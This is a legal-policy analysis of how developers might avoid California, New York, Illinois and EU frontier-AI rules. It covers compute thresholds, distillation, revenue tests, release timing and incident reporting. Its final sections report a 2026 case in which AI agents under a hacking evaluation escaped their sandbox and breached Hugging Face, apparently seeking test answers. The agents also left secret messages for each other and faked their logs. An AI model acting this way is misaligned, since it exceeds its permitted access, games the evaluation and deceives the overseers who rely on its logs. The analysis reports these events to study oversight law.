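In the EU, a company that modifies a model may become the provider of a separate one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decides case by case, but generally presumes a significant change when the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. One-third of Alder's 8 × 10^25 is about 2.7 × 10^25, so Cedar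 exceeds the threshold. If it had stopped at 2.5 × 10^25, it would probably have had no duties as a provider, although it would have used about twice the compute that Pistillo and Villalobos thought was enough to produce new capabilities.

A fixed fraction also leaves more room to modify the largest models. If training the original model took 9 × 10^26 operations, a company could add almost 3 × 10^26, about thirty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, before the presumption applied.

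Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company gets a fixed limit instead if it can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's compute. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts that limit at one-third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This is an eighth of what Cedar could use if it knew Alder's figure, so Cedar has good reason to estimate Alder's compute and to make the estimate high.

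### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a new "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student needs less compute than a model trained from scratch because the teacher has already done much of the learning. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two related methods that use trained agents to help train new ones, and estimate that reusing models in these ways can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten.

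That estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a typical saving. It is based partly on how much smaller student models are than their teachers, and a smaller student is not always as capable. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In another, reusing trained agents cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new system had to match an earlier one, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to surpass it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers did not design these experiments to measure such savings.

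Even the smaller figure matters for models near the threshold. If it held for frontier models, a student model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could match one that took more than 2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch.

Birch's student model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of California's threshold. SB 53 does not mention distillation. The teacher's compute would count only if the student were a modification of "a preceding foundation model", and a new network trained on another model's answers is hard to describe that way. The description would fit better if Birch had made the student by removing some of the teacher's parameters.

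The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 mentioned distillation in its definition of a frontier model. The New York State Senate's replacement text does not mention it, so the amended law is easier to avoid on this point than the original.

In the EU, Birch has duties only because its own 2 × 10^25 operations exceed the threshold. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher model, but Birch must normally count the operations that generated the teacher's outputs. If the total including those operations were only 8 × 10^24, the presumption would not apply.

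The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This is reasonable for text that a developer finds on the web, but a developer could also generate its own data, post it online, train on it, and leave the compute used to generate it out of the count. Posting the data would also make it available to rivals, which may discourage most developers.

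A developer could also train a teacher model above the compute threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model distilled from it. SB 53 partly covers this case, because training a frontier model makes a company a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. If the developer is large enough, it must have a safety framework for the teacher and report on the risks of using it internally. But it has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, and the student isn't one.

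The EU position is less clear for students that a developer distills from its own models. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. The teacher's duties might therefore extend to a student made by the same company, but the rule that excludes the teacher's compute suggests that they would not.

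Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any student model whose teacher model is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 above 10^24, so they thought regulators could cope. They added that the number could grow quickly because distillation takes few resources. A team of six made Orca, a small model that learned from OpenAI's models.

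A rule covering every model trained on another model's outputs would apply to almost any new language model, because the public web contains plenty of text written by strong models. Lawmakers could limit the rule to deliberate distillation above a minimum amount of compute, which would spare small teams like Orca's. Enforcing this narrower rule would require proving what a developer had trained on.

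### Enlarging a model, and spending more at use

A developer can enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and then continuing to train it. The larger model needs less training than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76%, depending on the method. Many of the experiments behind that range used small models such as BERT and GPT-2 Medium, and the 76% figure came from an image-recognition model, so the top of the range may not hold for frontier models.

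Today's laws mostly stop a developer that enlarges a model from hiding the compute used to train the original. That compute probably counts under SB 53, because an enlargement looks like a "material modification" of a preceding model. The European Commission expressly counts the compute behind any parameters that a developer merges or uses as a starting point. Neither adjusts for the compute that enlargement saves. If enlarging a model halves the compute required, a developer can honestly report 5 × 10^25 operations for a model that would otherwise have taken 10^26.

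To correct for this, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 for enlarged models, or to 2 × 10^25 on the most cautious assumption. This remedy seems awkward because better data and training methods also save compute, and a separate threshold for each would soon become unmanageable. A developer that adopts an efficient method to save money isn't evading the law, but its model still falls outside the state's oversight. Lowering the general threshold as methods improve would deal with both honest and evasive developers, if someone has the power to do it in time.

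The remaining route is to increase the compute a model uses to answer requests instead of the compute used to train it. For example, a developer can have the model produce many candidate answers to each request and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. Gains usually level off after that, but they may continue for mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

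By their figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 operations to answer. If it used 10^14 instead, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26. The laws would still count it at 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one, because none of them includes the compute used to answer. The state definitions refer only to training, and the passage that explains the EU's count refers to activities "prior to deployment".

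Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would choose this route just to avoid regulation, since it makes every request far more expensive. Their argument is persuasive for a chatbot with millions of users but less reassuring for the risks these laws address, because a single incident can be catastrophic and someone planning a cyberattack might pay a thousand times the usual price for one good answer. Developers also have commercial reasons to use the technique. Pistillo and Villalobos pointed to OpenAI's o1, which relies on it, as a sign that it might become more important.

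One proposal is to convert the extra compute a model uses to answer requests into its training equivalent and add it to the training total. But the conversion rate varies with the task, and the amount of compute per request can change after release. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the typical amount, the most the developer offers, or the most a determined customer could arrange.

### Who can check the count

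Developers calculate their own training compute, and many don't publish the result. Pistillo and Villalobos note that public estimates are missing for many models, so their own tallies may be too low. The state laws do little to make these figures public. SB 53 requires a transparency report to include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. New York's disclosure statement covers a developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that puts its model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations does not have to show anyone its calculation unless an investigator has some reason to ask.

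The EU requires more. A provider that crosses the threshold must report its compute to the European Commission to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. Providers that expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring their use of compute throughout the model's life. They may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.17 × 10^25. That margin is fair for a forecast made before training but harder to justify afterwards, when the developer has records of its chip use.

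California has at least recognised the problem in SB 53, which requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered. Filing a compute figure for every general-purpose model above, say, 3 × 10^25 operations would take a developer little effort, and the state could see which models were just below the 10^26 threshold.

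### Would another test work better?

In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) argue that regulators should generally target AI's uses and its effects on people rather than its technical properties. They point to systems that already match the best capabilities with much less compute, and to large gains from simple changes after training. On this view, a compute threshold misses dangerous models and encourages developers to build more of them. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, likewise warns that the EU's threshold rewards providers for getting under it without making their models less dangerous.

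Wang and Barocas describe a precedent in crop breeding. EU law on genetically modified organisms targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and also produce crops with commercially useful traits. Those crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law restricted.

Wang and Barocas also complain that compute thresholds catch harmless systems such as climate models. This objection is weaker against the laws discussed here, which cover only general-purpose models. The European Commission, for example, places a model trained only to simulate weather outside its rules, however much compute it took. But this kind of exclusion could also help a less cooperative developer. If a company trained an enormous model solely to find flaws in software, it could argue that the model lacked the design for "generality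 of output" that SB 53 requires of the models it covers, even though the model might be an excellent hacking tool.

The case for counting compute is mainly practical. A legislator can write the threshold in one line, developers can tell in advance whether it applies to them, and it takes effect before there is a model that could cause harm. Even Wang and Barocas accept technical thresholds where rules about use would be impractical, the possible harm is severe and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They give catastrophic harm as a reason to intervene early. Laufer and colleagues also found, in their model of weak safety rules, that regulating only the companies that put models to use has its own dangers. For frontier AI, then, a compute threshold is easier to defend than Wang and Barocas's general argument suggests.

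A capability test would be closer to what legislators care about. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 included one, which extended the bill to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The test would have covered distilled models, enlarged models and models from efficient newcomers, and it would not have become less strict as training methods improved. Legislators removed it from the final version.

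Developers could get around a capability test by making their models do badly on it. As Wang and Barocas explain, a model's results depend heavily on prompting, fine-tuning and other adaptations. A developer that wanted a low score could test the model without its usual tools, or give it little time to answer. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so developers would also have to forecast whether the law would apply.

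The EU considers capability as well as compute, so the European Commission can cover a model below the threshold, and a provider can seek an exemption for one above it. To do so, the provider can submit benchmark results showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model that once matched them may later fall short without having changed. The Commission has made the exemption fairly narrow. The provider must supply the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't rely on its own safeguards to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also reverse an exemption if it later learns that the information was misleading.

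The Commission can designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Of the powers in current laws, this one best addresses distillation and heavy use of compute at inference, because it doesn't depend on how the developer achieved the result. But the Commission first has to notice the model, and a developer that believes its model is below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission.

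Cost is another possible test. SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, which was roughly the price of that much training in 2024. The bill valued compute at average market prices for cloud services, so a company with its own chips couldn't avoid coverage by charging itself a low internal price. But a fixed sum buys more compute as prices fall. If prices halved, a developer could double its training compute and still be under the cost limit. The bill also let developers assess the cost themselves, requiring only that the assessment be reasonable.

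Combining tests makes avoidance harder only if a model that fails one test can still be covered. Under SB 1047, a developer could avoid coverage by keeping either its compute or its cost below the limit. If a law instead covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and every model that matched their capabilities, a developer would have to stay below both thresholds. Such a law would also cover more harmless models, but the burden would be modest in the states, where most duties fall only on large developers.

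## Thresholds set by revenue, ownership and location

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that passes the compute threshold faces the heaviest duties only if it is "large", meaning that it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

A developer below the revenue threshold has far fewer duties. According to CalMatters' copy of SB 53, its transparency report needs only a web address, contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and follow the whistleblower rules. It doesn't have to write a safety framework, publish risk assessments or send the state anything about internal use.

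Even these lighter duties are hard to enforce, because the penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, names only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a critical safety incident would face no penalty under that section, although the Attorney General might try using California's general law against unlawful business practices. New York's penalties for reporting failures have the same limit.

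### A rich laboratory with few customers

Dogwood, another imaginary developer, has raised $3 billion from investors and spends $1.5 billion a year on research. It earns $20 million from a few early customers. Its new model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and is as capable as any on the market. Money from selling shares isn't revenue, so Dogwood is not a large developer and can release the model with the short report.

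Legislators excluded companies with modest revenue on purpose. The Assembly committee analysis in CalMatters' record of the bill lists raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. But the companies that legislators said they wanted to spare were behind the frontier, and Dogwood is at it. The Act also gives the Department of Technology the task of keeping the definition of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is a poor measure of resources when a company is funded mainly by investment. Dogwood therefore benefits from a loophole, even if it did nothing to create it.

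Dogwood would be large if a rich investor counted as its affiliate. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates may include major investors. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries, but it doesn't define control. A technology company with 60% of Dogwood's voting shares surely controls Dogwood, so that company's revenue would count toward Dogwood's total. A company with 30% of the shares, a board seat and a contract to supply all of Dogwood's chips is a much harder case. If five funds own 20% each, probably none of them is an affiliate.

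New York will collect some of the facts needed to settle such questions. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a privately held developer to list in its disclosure statement everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. California requires no such statement, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes.

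The weakness is that only large developers have to file. If Dogwood decides that its 30% investor isn't an affiliate, it also decides that it doesn't have to tell New York about the investor. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would not deter a company that spends $1.5 billion. Requiring every frontier developer to file would let the state check a developer's claim that it is small.

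### Groups of companies

The affiliate rule adds up sister firms' revenue but not their training compute, so two subsidiaries could still split the training and argue that neither is a frontier developer.

The rule also determines who is covered but not who must pay a penalty. A parent company could keep its models in a subsidiary with no assets. The subsidiary would be a large developer because of the parent's revenue, but the Attorney General might win a penalty against it and be unable to collect.

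The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required some courts to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies liable together, so that the state could recover the full amount from any of them. This applied only if the companies had built their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the structure would frustrate an injunction or the recovery of penalties or damages. Purpose would have been difficult to prove, because most corporate structures also have a tax or financing reason.

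SB 53 has no equivalent clause. Its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, so few groups would reorganise to avoid a fine. The clause would matter more in a law with larger fines.

### Revenue that arrives too late

Elm has revenue of $450 million in 2026. Its 2027 revenue passes $500 million in March, it releases a model in April that is alarmingly good at finding software flaws, and its revenue for the year reaches $2 billion. Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, Elm does not become a large developer until 1 January 2028.

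On that day it needs a framework that covers its frontier models, including the April one. But it must publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments only when it next releases a new or substantially modified model, so it may never have to publish any for the April release. The delay also applies when revenue falls. A developer whose revenue drops to $400 million leaves the large category the following January, even if it still sells the same models.

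This looks like a deliberate exclusion. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them. They can tell from last year's accounts, but not from a forecast of this year's revenue. Elm would be exploiting a loophole if it rushed a risky release into December, or arranged for customers to start paying in January so that it stayed below the threshold for another year.

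Lawmakers could cover any developer that exceeded the threshold last year or expects to exceed it this year. SB 53 already relies on a developer's intentions when it counts compute, so relying on a developer's expectations would not be a new approach for the Act.

### A buyer that has trained nothing

Now suppose Dogwood sells its model outright to Fir, an online retailer with $4 billion in revenue that has never trained a frontier model. Fir offers the model to 50 million customers under its own name.

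SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Fir has done neither, so it does not have to publish a framework or transparency report, or report incidents. Dogwood probably "deployed" the model when it handed it over, because the term includes making a model available to a third party for use or copying. But Dogwood is small, so it owes only the short report. The model has moved from a company with light duties to one with none, while its potential for harm has grown.

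Nothing in the findings suggests that legislators meant to leave buyers out, so this is a loophole, though a limited one. If Fir had commissioned the model, the Attorney General could argue that Fir "initiated" the training. If Fir had bought Dogwood instead of the model, Dogwood would have become Fir's affiliate and therefore counted as large. And if Fir did enough further training, it could become a frontier developer itself.

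New York's law requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the model changes. It also lets the state's new office fine "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a required statement. That provision may not cover Fir, because the law never defines a large frontier model and requires statements only from large frontier developers. Lawmakers could close the gap by treating anyone who acquires and deploys a frontier model as its developer.

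The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap by defining a provider to include a company that has a model developed and markets it under its own name. That definition covers a company that commissions a model, but one that buys a finished model could still dispute whether it applies.

### Developers abroad, and open weights

Ginkgo is based overseas, earns $2 billion a year and has no office in the United States. If it offers its model to Californians through an app, moving its headquarters won't exempt it from California's law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The revenue test also includes sales made elsewhere, so all $2 billion counts.

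The result is much the same if Ginkgo only posts its weights online. California and New York both define deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, and neither law exempts open-source developers. SB 53 has no clause on location, so Ginkgo could argue that the law doesn't cover it, since courts usually hesitate to apply a state's law to conduct elsewhere.

New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A New York bank that ran Ginkgo's weights on its own computers would seem to meet this test, even if Ginkgo's licence forbade that use. In Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer itself must develop, deploy or operate the model in the state, so an Illinois bank's use alone might not be enough.

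The law deliberately doesn't cover a developer that stays out of the state altogether. Bradford Newman, a lawyer whom Cybersecurity Law Report interviewed, expects large companies to design for the strictest regime unless they decide to leave some jurisdictions. The loophole appears when Ginkgo sells the model abroad to a company like Fir, which then offers it to Californians. Ginkgo can say that it acted overseas, and the buyer has trained nothing. It is also hard to make a company abroad pay a penalty, even where the law plainly covers it.

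The EU's AI Act explicitly applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Before doing so, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documentation, deals with the AI Office, and must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act.

The EU's open-source exemption offers little to a frontier developer. It excuses a provider from writing technical documentation and appointing a representative if the provider releases the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers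 that charge for access or limit the licence to research do not qualify either.

Lawmakers had reasons for and against a wider exemption for open models. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, outside experts can examine such models, but anyone can alter them for harmful purposes. The EU compromised by relaxing the paperwork for weaker open models, whose openness already provides some of the same information. A company could exploit this by distilling a strong model into an open one below the compute threshold, but that would mainly be a weakness in the threshold.

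### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing a law's coverage on the developer's characteristics. Its sample text covers any entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could change the amount, or count only spending on compute.

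They compare AI developers with banks. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve each drug. A financial product can become dangerous overnight because of something its bank does, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution rather than to each product. Some risks at an AI developer likewise have little to do with any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the systems that check for dangerous behaviour.

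Basing coverage on the company would also simplify the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find, and separately before especially risky decisions. It would then hardly matter whether a model was new or "substantially modified", the phrase that let Birch release its model without publishing its risks.

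| Developer | California and New York | EU, if the model is on its market | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood: rich, little revenue | Short report, no penalty for omitting it | Full duties | Covered |
| Elm: passes $500 million in the year of release | Heavy duties from the next January | Full duties | Covered at once if it plans to spend enough |
| Fir: buys a finished model | Probably no duties | Arguable | Not covered unless its own research costs enough |
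| Ginkgo: based abroad | Covered if it offers the model or its weights there | Full duties, plus a representative | Covered if it spends enough |

The spending test would also create gaps. Suppose a cloud company gives Dogwood $600 million of computing in exchange for shares. Dogwood could leave the computing out of its reported spending and report $900 million. A rule like SB 1047's, which valued compute at market prices, would prevent this. Dogwood could also record research salaries as product support, which outsiders would find harder to detect than a missing training run.

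Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to divide their spending among several entities. They argue that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, as common control tests in banking do, and that with so few frontier developers, any such split would be obvious. That is plausible for famous companies, but their sample text refers only to "an individual or entity" and has no affiliate clause, so SB 53 is better drafted on this point.

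They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer, but argue that the companies at the frontier would still need rules of their own. A spending test alone would therefore exempt the least cooperative developer if it spent less than the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss combined tests. SB 53 uses one, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both a compute test and a revenue test. The law would be harder to avoid if a frontier developer counted as large when it had either $500 million in revenue or, say, $500 million in AI spending. Dogwood would then have the full duties of a large developer.

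### What a lower line would cost small firms

The main argument for exempting small companies is that many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose that writing a framework, running the assessments and reporting on them costs $3 million a year, whatever the developer's size. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 3% for one at the $100 million threshold that legislators first proposed. A large competitor would hardly notice the expense, so a low threshold could help the biggest developers keep their lead. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that officials with AI expertise are scarce and should spend their time on the companies that matter most.

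For now, few small companies would be affected, because only frontier developers count and $3 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As training gets cheaper, the compute test will exclude fewer companies and the revenue threshold will matter more.

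Lowering the revenue threshold is the wrong way to cover Dogwood. The same $3 million is 15% of its revenue but only 0.2% of its research budget. Legislators would have to set the threshold below $20 million, which would also cover every struggling start-up that managed to train a large enough model. Adding a spending test would cover Dogwood without covering those start-ups. Smaller frontier developers could continue to publish the short report, with a modest penalty for failing to publish it or for hiding an incident.

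## When duties begin: deployment, internal use and incident reports

Even when a law covers a developer, most of the duties it imposes start only when there is an event such as a release or an accident. The developer usually decides when to release a model, and it has some control over when it concludes that an accident was serious enough to report.

### What counts as a release

Birch finishes training a new frontier model in January, and its engineers use the model every day to write code and run experiments. In April it gives 40 corporate customers access under an "evaluation agreement", and they use the model to work on their own software. In October it makes the model available to everyone.

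Under SB 53, Birch must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys the model. In AGORA's copy of the Act, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Birch's engineers are not third parties, so three months of internal use trigger no report. The 40 customers are third parties, but the definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Birch will argue that its customers were evaluating the model until October. The Attorney General could answer that companies don't run their own software on a model for six months mainly to evaluate it. The Act doesn't settle whether Birch's purpose or the customers' purpose counts.

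Without the exclusion, a developer would have to publish its risk findings before giving the model to the outside testers who help produce them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* widens the exclusion slightly to cover "researching" as well. Lawmakers could keep the exclusion and still stop Birch by limiting it to recipients who send their findings to the developer and don't use the model in their own business.

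The EU's AI Act relies on a different event, "placing on the market". A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Birch's preview would probably count if any of the 40 customers were in the EU. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Birch probably couldn't exempt the preview by calling it testing, because use in live customer software looks like testing in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

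A provider can also place a model on the EU market by building it into a product it sells, without supplying the model itself. The Act's preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Birch would be the first to decide whether writing its chatbot's code is "essential" to providing the chatbot.

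Some EU duties start earlier, including the duty to notify the Commission about crossing the compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life also begins with its main training run, and the provider should manage systemic risk from then on. That position is in tension with the exclusion for development before market placement, and a provider could challenge it in court.

### What developers owe for internal use

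SB 53 regulates internal use, but lightly. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer's regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents whether or not they have released the model.

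The word "any" weakens the duty to send summaries, because a developer that assesses nothing in a quarter has nothing to summarise. Its framework must describe how it approaches such assessments, but the Act sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly it does them. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company in this position has a reason to skip its assessments or make them less rigorous.

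The summaries that developers do submit may not reach many people. California exempts them from its public records law and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The Act lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but this provision does not cover the summaries of internal risk. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because these assessments may be the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

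They also expect internal use to become more important. Developers will probably be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, which will often be more capable than any on sale and may run with fewer safeguards. A developer could use a model to speed up its own research for a year and gain a great deal without publishing anything about the model's risks.

The arguments for lighter rules on internal use support making reports confidential more than making them less detailed. Publishing details of an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets, and no customer can misuse a model that only its developer can reach. But a thief can still steal the weights, and the model itself can still get out of control.

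### A chain of small updates

After the October release, Birch updates its model every month, and each update raises the model's score on a test of hacking skill by three percentage points. Birch's framework defines a "substantially modified" version as one that scores at least ten points higher than the version before it. After a year the score has risen by 36 points, but Birch has published no new assessment because no single update reached the ten-point threshold.

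Alder makes the same updates under a policy that differs by a few words. It compares each version with the last one whose risks it reported. Its fourth update is 12 points above that baseline, so it publishes a report, and that version becomes the new baseline. By the end of the year it has published three reports.

SB 53 permits either policy on its face, since it leaves the test to the developer. Legislators could require Alder's baseline without choosing the number of points. They could also require a new report after a fixed period, say six months, for any model that has changed at all. This would cover improvements that the developer's test doesn't measure.

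### The Hugging Face attack under California law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. According to Arnold and Llerena, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Researchers had switched off the safety filters that normally block such activity and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

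KQED reported that California's law did not require OpenAI to tell the state. It said the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Neither reason matches the text of the Act, although the conclusion may still be right.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Another is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. What happened at OpenAI could fairly be called loss of control, but nobody was hurt, so neither definition applies.

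A critical safety incident can also be harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The conduct in July fits the definition of catastrophic risk well. That definition covers a developer's "development" and "use" of a model as well as its deployment, and it names both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. But the damage was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. According to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, lost equity value does not count as property damage, so a fall in Hugging Face's share value would not have counted toward the $1 billion.

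The remaining kind of incident requires no harm, so KQED's first reason fails for it. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The evaluation exception appears only in this part of the definition. If a model under test caused a death by escaping its developer's control, the developer would have to report it, whatever the test was for. The exception is also narrower than KQED's summary suggests. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably could not rely on the exception because, as far as they knew, the test was not designed to include an attack on a real company.

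When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. By September, the San Francisco news site Mission Local had reported that an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on is close to a textbook case of deceiving the developer to defeat monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face was aimed at someone other than the developer, so it matters here only as evidence of risk.

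Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining element, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in capability raise the possible consequences of an AI agent's actions, and that this incident was a long way from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. But the models had combined two of the behaviours that the Act lists as routes to catastrophe, and had done so outside any simulation. The Act gives no baseline for measuring the increase. If the baseline is what OpenAI and the state believed in June, the attack plausibly met the test. The findings in SB 53 support this reading, because they describe incident reports as a way for government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public".

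State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR published its findings about two weeks later, but the office kept its position in September, telling Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, and a court could read the definition more broadly than the office does.

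So OpenAI may well have had no duty to report, but that would be because the final element of the deception test is vague, not because evaluations are generally exempt. Another developer that believed KQED's summary might keep quiet about an injury that the law plainly required it to report.

The harm requirements also undermine SB 53's most urgent deadline. A developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in a hospital's network and threatens to shut down the ventilators, but hasn't yet hurt anyone. Unless the model has also deceived its developer in the way the law specifies, this isn't yet a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour duty doesn't apply when a warning would be most useful. New York's law has the same deadline and the same wording on deception,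 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### When the clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. The law doesn't define discovery, so a developer could delay reporting when it takes a judgment about deception or risk to decide whether an event counts as an incident.

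Suppose Birch's security team finds on 1 March that a model has falsified its logs. A committee studies the evidence and concludes on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident. If discovery means learning the facts, Birch must report to California by 16 March. If it means reaching the conclusion, Birch has until 4 April, and would have longer if the committee met less often.

Illinois avoids most of this problem. Its 72 hours run from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so Birch would probably have to report by 4 March. New York's original bill had a similar rule, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a change when she signed that bill, and her memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025),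 describes 72 hours from having "made or reached the determination" that an incident has occurred. On that wording, Birch's deadline would be 23 March. A developer that puts off its determination can therefore take longer to report than California's 15 days, despite the 72-hour limit.

The date of discovery would also have been hard to establish in OpenAI's case. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another research group, access to only 18 days of events, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question.

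### The same facts in New York, Illinois and the EU

Neither of the other two state laws would have applied in July, because their incident duties begin in January 2027. If they had been in force, OpenAI would have faced the same argument about deception and increased risk, since both states copied California's definition.

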